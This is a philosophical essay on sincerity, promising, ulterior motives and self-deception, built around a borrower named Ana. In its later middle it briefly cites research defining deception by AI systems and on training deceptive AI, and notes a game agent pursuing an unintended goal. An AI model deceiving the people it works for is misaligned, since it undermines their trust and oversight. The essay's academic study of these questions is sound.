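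Kierkegaard is writing about lasting convictions, and his standard would be too severe for a single intention. The gambling Ana's life expressed her intention for months before it stopped doing so. Kierkegaard also grants that the weak kind of double-minded person does will the good, "even though weakly", which is different from only pretending to. His demand for undivided willing also seems to rule out too much. Jech reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that wholehearted people needn't will only one thing, since wholeheartedness depends on the integrity of the will and not on how many objects it has. Jech's example is someone who loves music, chess and her mother without being divided about any of them. Jech replies that "one thing" can mean a single conception of how to live, which gives all her other concerns their place. On that reading, Ana can have many desires and still be wholehearted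 about the debt.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "sincerity" for something close to this inner unity. He suggests that one aspect of it is harmony between parts of a person that have different aims. The parts are all heard, agree on a policy and keep to it. This harmony breaks down when a motive missing from the person's official story takes over and acts against the agreement. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with honesty with oneself, and he accepts that someone can be sincere in his sense while lying to others, as when a secret opponent of the Nazis professes loyalty to his boss.

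For that reason, his idea can't tell us whether a statement is sincere. A swindler may have no inner conflict, while Ana may be badly conflicted and tell her brother the truth about it. But Carlsmith thinks that some people who give in to temptation are sincere to a considerable degree, because they regret what they do and would press a button to strengthen their will if they could. The Ana who gambles might well press it, but the Ana who keeps the money has already been offered something very similar, a standing order, and keeps putting it off.

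### Promising when one expects temptation

Ana may know about her urge to gamble before she says anything. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman calls it bad faith to promise without a commitment that would survive a better offer, so an ordinary intention to repay isn't enough. She also requires promisers to be realistic, meaning they blamelessly believe they will be able to do what they promise.

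Liberman thinks the source of doubt about whether a promise will be kept matters a great deal. A farmer, MacDonald, promises to give his daughter the farm within a few years, though they both know the government may seize the land for a highway. He can be fully committed to giving it to her, and he doesn't deceive her about the risk. The doubt is external because it concerns circumstances, not his will. When the doubt is about the promiser's own strength of will, Liberman thinks the promise is either in bad faith or unrealistic.

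We can compare the two kinds of doubt at the same odds. If Ana will earn the money only by getting to work thirty days in a row, and her bus runs on nine days in ten, she again has about a 4 per cent chance. If she tells her brother about the bus, she can promise in good faith to do everything she can, although Liberman might well call the promise unrealistic at such odds. If the obstacle is instead her urge to gamble, warning her brother may keep her from deceiving him, but it doesn't make her any more committed, because the warning is about what she herself may choose to do.

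Ana might try to avoid the difficulty by promising less. Liberman reports Berislav Marušić's objection to promising only to try when the action is entirely up to the speaker. Someone who promises his partner that he will try to be faithful treats being unfaithful as bad luck rather than his own choice. A conditional promise doesn't help Ana either, because a promise to repay unless she is seriously tempted to gamble commits her to very little. If she promises to repay even when seriously tempted, she is as uncertain as before about whether she will.

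Marušić defends promising against the evidence in at least some cases. On his view of intention, a person who decides to do something thereby comes to believe that she will do it, and this belief rests on her reasons for acting, not on evidence about how she usually behaves. Ana has to decide whether to gamble, so she needn't treat her record as settling the matter. If she has good reason to repay and decides to, she can believe that she will and say so sincerely. Liberman would answer that she owes the repayment to someone else, and that taking on such an obligation is disrespectful if she believes there is a significant chance that she will give in.

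Marušić seems right that Ana can't make up her mind just by consulting her record. A gambler who only forecast his own behaviour would never resolve to stop. A promise can also make the speaker more likely to do what she promises. Liberman allows for this case, which David Owens calls a "prophylactic promise". If Ana's promise raised her daily chance of holding out from 90 to 99 per cent, her chance of lasting thirty days would rise from about 4 to about 74 per cent. A rule against promising whenever one doubts one's own will could therefore stop people from making promises that would help them.

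But even if Ana is entitled to believe she will repay, her reasons for repaying don't give her brother much evidence that she will. He can't decide whether she gambles, so he has to rely on what he knows about her, including her record. If she knows she has given in on one day in ten and lets him order the roof without telling him so, she misleads him about how far he can count on the money, even if she fully intends to repay it.

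## When something other than truth drives the statement

Ana may also have competing motives for what she tells her brother. Under a dominance criterion for speech, a statement is insincere if an aim other than telling the truth controls its content. Applying this criterion to Ana means asking only why she said she intends to repay, not whether she will.

The lying Ana clearly meets the criterion, since she speaks to keep her brother quiet. The candid Ana is a harder case. She intends to repay by June and knows that she does, but mentions it only because she wants a second loan. She wants the loan as much as any liar would, yet everything she tells her brother is true and she believes it.

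### Ulterior motives

*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) examines what a machine would have to represent to detect deception in conversation. It starts from Paul Grice's rule that people should say only what they believe to be true. In the paper's model, every speaker has following this rule as a default goal, but any ordinary goal can override it. A goal that does so is an ulterior motive, which speakers usually hide but don't have to.

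In the main example, Jones thinks a colleague, Smith, has earned a promotion. Pratt tells Jones that Smith got it by flattering the boss. How Jones should classify the remark depends on what he thinks Pratt believes and whether he thinks Pratt has an ulterior motive.

| What Pratt believes, according to Jones | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Smith earned the promotion | Lying | Misspeaking |
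| Pratt has no idea why Smith got it | Bullshitting | Ignorance |
| Smith got it by flattery | Paltering | False belief |

Paltering means misleading someone with true statements. A car dealer palters if he praises a car's excellent wheels to distract the buyer from its engine.

The classification is useful because each kind of remark calls for a different response. A listener might confront a liar, but would do better to show evidence to someone who is honestly mistaken. The listener doesn't always need to know the ulterior motive. A doctor whose patient asks for an addictive painkiller has to work out whether the patient wants more than relief from a headache, but not whether he plans to take the pills for fun or sell them. The theory also avoids the old dispute about whether liars must intend to deceive, because an intention to deceive is only one possible ulterior motive.

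A polite statement can be insincere without an ulterior motive, as Bridewell and Isaac (2018) define the term. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they imagine that Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer. Alistair says Will is the best, though he doesn't believe it, and Will auditions for a television talent show, where the judges laugh at him. In their account, the default rules are to be truthful, polite, brief and relevant, and any of the other rules may outrank truthfulness when they conflict. Deception proper occurs only when some other goal outranks these rules. Alistair was being polite, so he had no ulterior motive in this sense. Searle, Ridge and Stokke would still all call him insincere if he knew that he didn't believe what he said. The simpler dominance criterion does cover Alistair, because politeness determined what he said.

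The candid Ana raises the opposite problem. Like the car dealer, she believes what she says and has a further motive for saying it, but the dealer wants the buyer to overlook the engine, while she isn't hiding anything. If a motive is ulterior whenever the speaker cares about it more than about informing anyone, then a job applicant who truthfully lists her qualifications mainly to get hired is deceiving the employer. Bridewell and Isaac could answer that a motive counts only if it interferes with truthful speech, and Ana's doesn't, because she would say the same thing whether she wanted to be honest or to get the loan. That seems right, but it means that another motive, however strong, isn't enough to make a speaker deceptive.

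### Not caring whether it is true

To lie, Ana has to consider what she intends, if only to say the opposite. Another speaker might not care whether her statement is true. Frankfurt (1988), in *On Bullshit*, finds this indifference in a self-report by Fania Pascal. In a nursing home after having her tonsils out, Pascal told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt "just like a dog that has been run over". He was disgusted, and told her that she didn't know what such a dog feels like.

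Frankfurt thinks this reaction was absurdly intolerant, if it wasn't a joke that misfired, but he uses it to separate bullshit from lying. On Frankfurt's reading, Wittgenstein was bothered that Pascal wasn't even trying to describe her feelings accurately. She wasn't lying, because she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake in her description.

Ana could talk about her intentions in the same way. When her brother asks about the money, she says "I intend to repay you by June" because a responsible sister would say that, without considering whether she does intend to. If she does, her report is true only by luck.

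Frankfurt also describes an orator who gives a bombastic Fourth of July speech about God and the nation's founders. The orator wants his audience to think of him as a patriot and doesn't care what they believe about history. The offhand Ana similarly wants her brother to think well of her. But her statement is about herself, while the orator's speech is about the founders, so her brother is more likely to treat what she says as information.

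Isaac and Bridewell classify bullshit as deceptive because they think anyone who speaks without regard for the truth must have some other goal. That fits the orator, but Pascal may just have been repeating a phrase she had picked up. Not caring about the truth is different from being controlled by another aim, and we need different questions to find out about each.

### If the second loan were certain

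We can test whether someone is aiming at an outcome by imagining that she will get it whatever she does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this test. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome by acting if some alternative action would have been just as good for her had the outcome been guaranteed under it. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew it would burn.

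The formal definition concerns policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. Suppose an agent follows policy π in circumstances e. She intentionally causes an outcome O if she meets three conditions:

1. O belongs to a set of outcomes Y. Each outcome in Y has its own set of circumstances W, and e is among the circumstances for O.
2. For some alternative policy π′, EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed). Here EU is expected utility, and fixing Y means that in the circumstances W its outcomes turn out just as they would have under π.
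3. No smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality.

The third condition excludes both side effects, like the burnt car, and outcomes that would have happened anyway. If Ana's brother would have lent her the money whatever she did, she didn't intentionally cause him to lend it.

Suppose the second loan is worth 100 to the candid Ana, and an awkward conversation about the debt is worth -1. Speaking is then worth 99 to her and staying silent is worth 0. If she were certain to get the loan anyway, silence would be worth 100 and she would have stayed silent, so she spoke to get the loan. She also intended her brother to believe her, because his belief was her means of getting it. Suppose she also foresaw that he would order a new roof as a result. She didn't intend him to order it, because she would still have spoken to get the loan if he were going to order the roof anyway.

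This guarantee test can correct a natural guess about an agent's aims. Ward and colleagues apply it to a computer agent that learned a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. So getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to go there.

But the guarantee test can't show whether Ana was sincere. The loan-seeking Ana, who thinks she is lying, can have the same numbers as the candid Ana, and both would stay silent if the loan were certain. The test shows why each of them spoke, but its result doesn't depend on whether she has the intention she reports, or thinks she has it.

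### If she had no such intention

To find out whether Ana is sincere, we need to ask whether she would still say "I intend to repay" if she had no such intention. The candid Ana might not. She might ask for the loan on other grounds, or not ask at all. If she wouldn't say it without the intention, then her wish for a loan explains why she raised the subject, but her intention explains why she was willing to say that she would repay.

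This missing-intention test matters to her brother because it affects how much evidence her statement gives him. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent confident that she intends to repay. If she would say she does whether or not it was true, her statement gives him no evidence, and he should stay at 50 per cent. If she would certainly say it when she had the intention, but only one time in five when she didn't, he should become about 83 per cent confident.

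The question has two versions, because we can imagine either that Ana lacks the intention or that she believes she lacks it. If the money-keeping Ana has no intention to repay, she fails the first version, because she says the words anyway. But she might not say them if she believed she had no such intention, in which case she passes the second. Searle's account of promising supports the first version, and Ridge's account of sincerity supports the second. The table uses the second, on the assumptions that the candid Ana wouldn't lie for the loan and that the gambling Ana spoke only to keep her brother informed.

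| Version | Would she say it if the loan, or her brother's patience, were certain? | Would she say it if she believed she had no intention to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Lying Ana | No | Yes |
| Loan-seeking Ana | No | Yes |
| Candid Ana | No | No |
| Gambling Ana | Yes | No |
| Money-keeping Ana | Perhaps not | No |

Suppose Ana says she intends to repay a loan, and she wouldn't say so if she believed she had no intention of repaying it. Then she doesn't believe that, so she isn't lying about her intention, however much she wants the loan.

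The dominance criterion for speech is too strict if it counts as insincere everyone who would have made the same statement without believing it. Suppose a witness testifies that his brother was at home on the night of a robbery. He would have said so to protect his brother even if it were false, but they did spend the whole evening there playing cards. We would trust his testimony less if we knew how ready he was to lie, but he is telling the court what he believes. Likewise, the candid Ana might have been willing to lie for the loan but not needed to. Her report of her intention is still sincere on both Searle's and Ridge's accounts.

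### Two motives, habits and hidden motives

Both tests become harder to use when a speaker has more than one sufficient motive. Suppose the candid Ana also wants her brother to know where he stands, and this is worth 5 to her, so that speaking is now worth 104. Silence would be worth only 100 if the loan were certain, and only 5 if her sister were going to tell him instead, so she would speak in either case. Testing one motive at a time therefore suggests that she spoke for neither reason, even though either would have been enough.

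Ward and colleagues allow for cases like this by fixing several outcomes together. If Ana were certain to get the loan and her brother were certain to learn of her intention, silence would be worth 105. Guaranteeing only one of these outcomes would leave silence worse than speaking, so she intended both. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, but wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, which is a side effect.

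The same trick is less helpful with the missing-intention test. Ana may care enough about honesty to tell her brother the truth when she has nothing to gain, but want the loan enough to lie for it. When she intends to repay, both motives give her reason to say so. Her brother could ask what she would say if she didn't intend to repay and no loan were available. If she would admit it, that would only show she is honest when she has nothing to gain, and he wants to know about a conversation in which she wanted a loan. There may be no answer to which motive was dominant.

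Habitual statements are hard to classify because the speaker may have no aim at all. Many people say "I'll pay you back" whenever someone buys them a coffee. They would say it even if the coffee were free, so they don't say it to get the coffee. They might also say it with no intention of paying, so they don't say it out of concern for the truth. Only routine drives the statement. If Ana says it automatically and does intend to pay, it seems harsh to call her insincere, but her brother shouldn't give her words much weight.

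Perhaps Ana once noticed that people lend more readily to someone who mentions repayment, and she made a habit of it. If loans had always come easily, she would never have started. In that case, the guarantee test reveals the purpose of the habit, even though it reveals no purpose in what she said today. But that purpose explains how she came to talk this way, and she may have forgotten it long ago.

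Asking someone about a hidden motive may not reveal it. If Ana's brother asks whether she would say the same thing if the loan were certain, she will answer from what she believes about herself. If her hidden motive is to keep the money, she might honestly say yes and be wrong. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their test, in which an observer fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent acts differently. It gives the same answers as the formal definition if the agent always does what best serves her goals, whatever the observer changes, and changes course only when she gains by it. Few people behave this way, especially when they speak out of habit.

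Ana's brother could still try this test by promising her the second loan whatever she says about the first. But his generosity might make her grateful, or guilty enough to start saving, which would change what he is trying to test. Ward and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the language model GPT-4, because changing one detail of a request may also have changed how the model understood it or which of its goals prevailed.

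He has even less control over the missing-intention test, because he can't remove her intention and ask again. He can only look at other occasions. If Ana has told him before that she didn't expect to pay for something, even when admitting it was against her interest, he has some reason to think she would admit it now if that were the case.

### Deceiving without knowing it

If Ana's brother can't learn her motives by asking her, he might look for a pattern in her mistakes. People usually drop an ordinary mistake once someone points it out. But when he corrects one of Ana's, she soon makes another that also leaves the money in her account. He can predict her actions much better by assuming she is trying to keep the money than by listening to her explanations.

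Some people would say that Ana therefore intends to keep the money and is deceiving her brother, whether or not she is aware of it. On this broad view, intent is whatever causes behaviour that reliably achieves a goal, even when obstacles arise, and it doesn't require a conscious plan. Deception is then the use of signals that persist because they give others false beliefs, and self-deception may be different parts of a mind working towards different ends.

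Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, adopt a behavioural definition of deception for computer systems. One agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other accepts something false, and the deceiver does not itself act as though that thing were true. An agent "believes" something here only in the sense that it would act differently if the thing were false. The Ana who keeps the money nearly meets this definition, because her brother accepts that she intends to repay and she plans her spending as though she doesn't. Whether she intentionally causes him to wait is less certain, but we can apply the guarantee test by asking whether she would still bring up June if he were going to be patient anyway.

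Starace and colleagues acknowledge that wilful ignorance and uncertainty make it harder to separate deception from persuasion in people. They think the problem disappears for algorithms because the developer decides what an algorithm treats as true. Nobody designed Ana, so her case remains difficult.

A broad definition of deception, one that depends only on how signals affect others' beliefs, runs into trouble even when human self-knowledge isn't involved. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a predator that imitates its prey's mating flash. The flash misleads the prey at first, but they eventually learn to treat it as equally likely to come from a mate or a predator, and it no longer gives them a false belief. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis are willing to say that the flash has then stopped being deceptive, though they agree that it seems deceptive. Ana's brother might similarly learn to ignore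 everything she says about money. On the traditional definition, the lying Ana would still be lying because she would still be trying to deceive him, but the broad definition leaves out that attempt.

The main objection to the broad view is that it erases the difference between lying and bias. A liar already knows the truth and could choose to tell it, but a biased speaker has to discover it first, and trying harder to say what she thinks won't help. If both are called insincere, Ana's brother no longer knows whether to confront her or go through the bank statements with her. He may also accuse her of something she can't rebut, since her honest protest that she believes what she said would count as evidence of how well the deception works.

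People who hold the broad view can meet part of this objection by reserving "lying" for speakers who know what they are doing, and saying that the Ana who keeps the money deceives her brother unconsciously. Her brother would then have a name for the pattern he has noticed, and could ask her to change it without calling her a liar. Defenders of the broad view can also answer the worry about unfair accusations by pointing out that a description may be accurate even if people will misuse it.

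That is a reasonable way to talk about deception, but it doesn't show that Ana was insincere. A pattern of convenient mistakes is evidence that her wish to keep the money influences what she believes about herself. If she would have told her brother the truth had she known it, her wish distorted her beliefs, but she was still honest. If she half knew the truth and deliberately avoided finding out more, it is much harder to deny that she was insincere.

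## What a self-deceived speaker believes

On Searle's view, when the Ana who keeps the money reports that she intends to repay it, her report is sincere only if she believes it. So far we have assumed she believes it, since she says it with a clear conscience. But self-deceived people often have clear consciences, and philosophers disagree about what they believe.

The disagreement starts from a comparison with deceiving someone else. A typical deceiver knows the truth and sets out to make his victim believe a falsehood. If one person is both deceiver and victim, she apparently has to believe the truth and the falsehood at once, and to carry out a plan that would fail if she noticed it. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, calls the first problem the static puzzle and the second the dynamic puzzle.

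### Two contradictory beliefs

Donald Davidson accepted that a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, believing p and also believing not-p is different from believing "p and not-p". A person can hold both beliefs if her mind isn't fully integrated and she never puts them together. In a passage that Dion Scott-Kakures quotes in *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (ed. Pedrini, 2012), Davidson says that the thought that something is true motivates the person to make herself believe the opposite, perhaps just by turning away from the evidence. The unwelcome belief then persists alongside the one it produced.

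On this account, Ana believes that she doesn't intend to repay her brother. The thought is painful, so she dwells on how fond she is of him until she also believes that she does intend to repay him. She believes what she says, so she meets Searle's condition for a sincere report. Oddly, she is also lying on the traditional definition, because she believes that what she says is false and wants her brother to believe it.

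Mele's main objection is that we rarely need the second belief to explain what self-deceivers do. Suppose a husband assures his friends that his wife is faithful but treats her with distrust. He may believe that she is faithful and suspect that he is wrong. Since a suspicion is weaker than a belief, he can have both without contradiction.

Davidson's defenders could reply that a suspicion doesn't fit Ana well. If she believed she intended to repay but suspected she might not, she would have a reason to accept the standing order as a precaution, but she keeps putting it off. Her wish to keep the money explains the delay without any belief about her own intentions. The husband's distrust is hard to explain unless he has had some thought about his wife, whereas Ana could plan to keep the money without noticing it. To show that she has the hidden belief, her brother would need to find conduct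 that makes sense only if she has it. Hiding her bank statements from him might qualify, since she would hardly bother unless she thought they revealed something.

Some psychologists have looked for physical evidence of the hidden belief. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some listeners wrongly said that a recording of their own voice was someone else's, yet their skin responded as it does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these listeners believed both that the voice was theirs and that it was not, and were unaware of one of these beliefs. Mele points out that something less than a belief may be enough to cause a bodily response, and that another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. Sackeim later conceded that the responses might not demonstrate belief.

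More recent work has the same difficulty. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* reports skin responses typical of deception in people who had received only uncertain feedback about their performance. The paper suggests that they may have been telling a "partial lie", or may have deceived themselves before they deceived anyone else, and the skin responses fit both explanations.

### One false belief

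Mele thinks that most self-deceivers have only the false belief, and that they come to it through biased handling of evidence. He doesn't offer a full definition, but he proposes four conditions that are together enough for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats data that are relevant to p, or seem to be, in a motivationally biased way.
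3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The data she has support not-p better than they support p.

One of Mele's examples of motivated bias is a study by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. The men showed a much smaller difference, and in the opposite direction. When the article described only modest dangers, the women's caffeine habits made no difference. The women who doubted the article had apparently read it more critically or less carefully because it threatened them. They didn't need to believe its claims first in order to reject them.

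Ana could reach her belief in a similar way, by treating the locked deposit as a sign that she is careful with money and the standing order as paperwork she hasn't got round to. If this is how she comes to believe that she intends to repay, she has no contrary belief, and her report is false but sincere.

Critics ask why people deceive themselves about some things and not others, if a wish is all it takes. Mele's answer draws on a theory of how people test hypotheses. They stop testing once they are confident enough, and how much confidence they need depends on which mistake they most want to avoid. For example, the parents of a man accused of treason may need little evidence to believe he is innocent, because wrongly thinking him guilty would be agonising. His colleagues in the intelligence service may need much more, because wrongly thinking him innocent could put them in danger.

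The dominance criterion then applies to belief as well as to action and speech. Ana would hate to conclude wrongly that she was cheating her brother, while wrongly thinking herself honest does her no harm before June. If her brother wrongly thinks her honest, he could lose the money for a roof. The same bank statements might therefore convince him, but not her, that she is cheating him.

José Luis Bermúdez objects that people don't deceive themselves every time a wish lowers the amount of evidence they need to believe something. William Talbott thinks an intention to deceive oneself makes the difference. Mele replies with the example of Don, who hopes that a paper he has written is ready to submit but revises it for another week. When a journal rejects it, he convinces himself that the referees were wrong. If Don formed an intention to deceive himself only on the second occasion, something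 must explain why he formed it then, and that same thing could have biased him without the intention. Perhaps he badly wanted to avoid submitting a weak paper but cared much less about judging the referees fairly. This seems a good reply, though it doesn't let us predict when people will deceive themselves.

A different complaint is that Mele makes self-deception too comfortable. Kent Bach argues that a self-deceiver has to keep pushing the truth away because it keeps coming to mind. If a betrayed husband formed a biased belief in his wife's fidelity and never thought about it again, Bach wouldn't call him self-deceived. Mele denies that such tension is necessary, but he is willing to add it to his list. In the 2012 collection he proposes two more conditions:

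5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. She reaches her belief by reflective reasoning, and wrongly thinks that she is reasoning properly.

The fifth condition affects how honest Ana is with her brother. If she consciously thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she doesn't really intend to repay him, she is still more confident that she does than that she doesn't, which is enough for sincerity on Marsili's view. But if she says only "I intend to repay you", she leaves out a doubt that her brother would want to hear about.

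Self-deception can occasionally be deliberate. Mele imagines a forgetful prankster called Ike, who writes in his diary that he was "particularly brilliant in class today", knowing it is false and expecting to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Robert Audi would say that Ike has caused his own deception without being self-deceived. If Ike now boasts to a friend about that class, he is sincere, even though he planned the deception. A dominant motive to deceive can therefore produce a belief that the person later reports sincerely.

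### Knowing the truth and avowing the falsehood

Audi thinks Mele has left out a split in the self-deceiver's mind. On his view, a self-deceived person unconsciously knows the truth, or at least believes it, and sincerely avows the falsehood without believing it. He says one might almost call the avowal "virtual belief". So Ana unconsciously knows that she does not intend to repay. She is disposed to tell herself and her brother that she does, but that disposition falls short of a belief.

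Tamar Gendler also denies that self-deceivers believe what they profess. She treats self-deception as a kind of pretence, in which a person imagines that something is true and lets the fantasy play much of the role in her conscious life that a belief normally would. This pretence is make-believe and needn't be performed for other people.

Ana's report would then be insincere by Searle's condition, because she lacks the belief it expresses. Audi still calls avowals like hers sincere, so he must mean something else by "sincere". He might mean that the speaker tells herself the same thing she tells everyone else.

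*The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* (van Fraassen, 1985) gives a reason for caution about trusting what people say to themselves, even though they have no audience to impress. Van Fraassen imagines walking down the street after Mme. X has told him that he no longer loves her. In his head, he explains to her at length that his affections have never faltered. These silent speeches would ordinarily count as the purest expressions of what he believes, yet he sounds to himself "like a cheap lawyer", bending the truth for a dishonest client. If van Fraassen is right, Ana's private assurances that she will pay in June may be speeches in her own defence, and her clear conscience doesn't show that she believes them.

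Self-deceivers often act on what they profess, which is a difficulty for Audi and Gendler. Sid, who thinks that Roz is playing hard to get, goes on pursuing her, which would be strange if he knew that she didn't love him. A defender of the pretence view can reply that people also act on make-believe when little is at stake. Ana might turn down a dessert because she is "saving for my brother" and still put her pay rise where he can't get at it. On this view, people should stop acting on the fantasy when something important depends on the truth. If they don't, it is hard to see how the fantasy differs from a belief.

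### In between

The three answers so far all assume that Ana either believes that she intends to repay or doesn't. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, argues that there is sometimes no yes-or-no answer to whether a person believes something. He thinks that believing something is having a cluster of dispositions, including to say it, to feel certain things and to act in certain ways, and that a person may have only some of them. He compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Calling the computer simply stable or unstable would be misleading, and it would be more accurate to say when it crashes.

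Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues with complete conviction that all races are equally intelligent. But black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a black student makes a good comment than when other students do. Schwitzgebel thinks we should say neither that she believes the races are equally intelligent nor that she doesn't. A simple answer may still do in a particular conversation. Someone predicting which side she will take in a debate can say she believes it, while a black student deciding whether to take her class might reasonably say she doesn't.

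Juliet needn't be deceiving herself, since she may know all about her bias. But José Eduardo Porcher, in the collection that Pedrini edited, defends a similar view of self-deception, on which we can't accurately describe self-deceivers as believing either the truth or the falsehood. This view fits the questions Ana's brother has about her quite well. He can say that she believes she intends to repay if he is wondering what she will tell their mother about the debt, but he shouldn't say so if he is deciding whether to order the roof.

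If Ana only half has the belief, Searle's condition doesn't settle whether her report is sincere. Schwitzgebel describes people like Juliet as completely sincere. Like Audi, he seems to judge sincerity by what a person consciously endorses, even when she doesn't fully believe it.

Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman give a firmer answer, that Juliet believes in equality. They think belief governs people's thoughtful, rational responses, while something else governs their habits and automatic reactions. Schwitzgebel replies that we praise Juliet for how she assesses the evidence but also blame her for her biased assumptions, so our reactions don't all fit one belief. Gendler and Zimmerman's answer would be hard to apply to Ana anyway, because choosing a deposit she can't touch until winter isn't an automatic reaction.

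In *The Limits of the Doxastic*, Crane and Farkas (2022) doubt that such mismatches always concern belief. Someone who favours men when hiring may be fully convinced that women are equally able and simply feel more comfortable around men. Similarly, Ana might fully believe that she intends to repay, while her liking for the money determines what she does with it.

That explains some of Ana's conduct but perhaps not all of it. Suppose she books a September holiday that she can afford only if she still has her brother's money. Liking money explains why she wants the holiday, but by booking it she also relies on having the money in September. We would expect someone who fully believed that she intended to repay in June to notice the clash. Schwitzgebel could fairly say that noticing it is part of having that belief, and that Ana lacks this part.

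### Ana's report on each account

| Account | What Ana believes about her intention | Is her report sincere on Searle's condition? | Does she say something she believes is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | That she intends to repay, and that she doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| Mele | That she intends to repay | Yes | No |
| Audi | Unconsciously, that she doesn't | No | Yes, but unconsciously |
| Schwitzgebel | Neither quite one nor the other | No definite answer | No definite answer |

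The choice of account also affects Ridge's verdict on her promise. If Audi is right, Ana doesn't believe she has the intention she is expressing, so her promise is insincere even for Ridge, who judges speakers by their own view of themselves. Stokke's verdict changes least, because he considers only conscious attitudes, and Ana's are much the same on all four accounts.

Given what we know about Ana, Mele's answer seems best, because her wish to keep the money and one convenient mistake explain everything she has done. Evidence that she was keeping a secret from herself or her brother would support Davidson's or Audi's answer.

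### Cold water and healthy hearts

The best-known experiment on this question concerns people who deny trying to do something they apparently did try to do. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, once before exercise and once after. Before the second attempt, the experimenters told some students that greater tolerance of the cold was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that lower tolerance was.

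In Quattrone and Tversky's study, students left an arm in cold water for as long as they could tolerate it. Leaving it in longer can't make a heart healthier. A longer time could at most be a sign of a healthy heart, and it isn't even that if the student stretched it on purpose. Yet Mele reports that the study offers considerable evidence that the students tried to shift their tolerance in the direction that meant good news. Most of them denied having tried. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it believed they hadn't tried and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

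Mele accepts that the students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but he thinks we can explain what they did without the hidden belief. We need only suppose that they wanted healthy hearts and thought a change in tolerance would be a good sign. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love. She believes she enrolled only because she wants to be a lawyer, and has no contrary belief at any level. If this story makes sense, as Mele thinks, someone can sincerely say "I'm doing it because I want to be a lawyer" while a different motive controls what she does.

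The experiment can't show whether Davidson or Mele is right, because a hidden belief and no belief would produce the same times and the same denials.

Later studies have found the same pattern with other tasks. In *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed how much pain they tolerated when this seemed to mean better skin in future, but claimed the opposite when they judged their own effort. The paper explains this with a "mixed belief" model, in which people divide their confidence between two causes of their behaviour, their own choice and something outside their control, and then shift the balance to suit themselves. Ana might similarly be 40 per cent confident that she chose to put off the standing order and 60 per cent confident that she was just busy. This resembles Schwitzgebel's view, although he thinks a single number often can't capture how a person's dispositions divide.

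*Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010) describes four experiments in which people were told to track dots on a screen as fast as possible, and that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it gave precise values. This may be why a standing order is such an awkward suggestion for Ana. It would replace "I intend to repay you", which she can interpret loosely, with a monthly payment of 200 that she either makes or doesn't.

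### Signalling to oneself

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, try to explain why anyone would produce evidence for her own benefit. In a self-signalling model, an action has its ordinary value and a further value as good or bad news about the person who does it. We can write a simple version as

V(x) = u(x) + λ × E[q | x]

Here u(x) is the ordinary value of action x, and q is how good some hidden trait of the person is. E[q | x] is how good she expects the trait to be after she sees herself do x, and λ is how much she cares about that expectation.

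Suppose that having a healthy heart is worth 20 units to a student, and that the pain of leaving her arm in the water longer makes her 3 units worse off. If she treats the longer time as real evidence about her heart, her confidence that it is healthy rises from 50 to 70 per cent. That rise is worth 4 units, so she gains 1 overall. If she admits to herself that she stretched the time on purpose, her confidence stays at 50 per cent and she loses 3.

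Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose two mechanisms, one that selects actions, including statements, and another that draws conclusions from them. They also allow that self-deceivers may not find their own statements fully credible. On this model, Ana's words to her brother are partly a message to herself. Saying "I intend to repay you" is easy and makes her feel like a good sister, provided that she doesn't discount the statement because it was easy to make.

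In one experiment, people sorted Korean characters into "male" and "female". Later, they had to guess each character's category before it appeared, then classify it once it did. Rewards for accurate guesses gave them a motive to see what they had predicted. Financial incentives reliably produced self-deceptive classifications, and the amount of self-deception varied with the incentives. People who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident.

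The result shows that people can repeatedly skew a judgement when doing so benefits them, but it doesn't show that they also hold an accurate one. A written character has no obvious sex, so it isn't clear what truth they would have been hiding from themselves. The model's division of labour doesn't settle the matter either, because a mechanism can select an action that serves some purpose without the person believing anything about that purpose.

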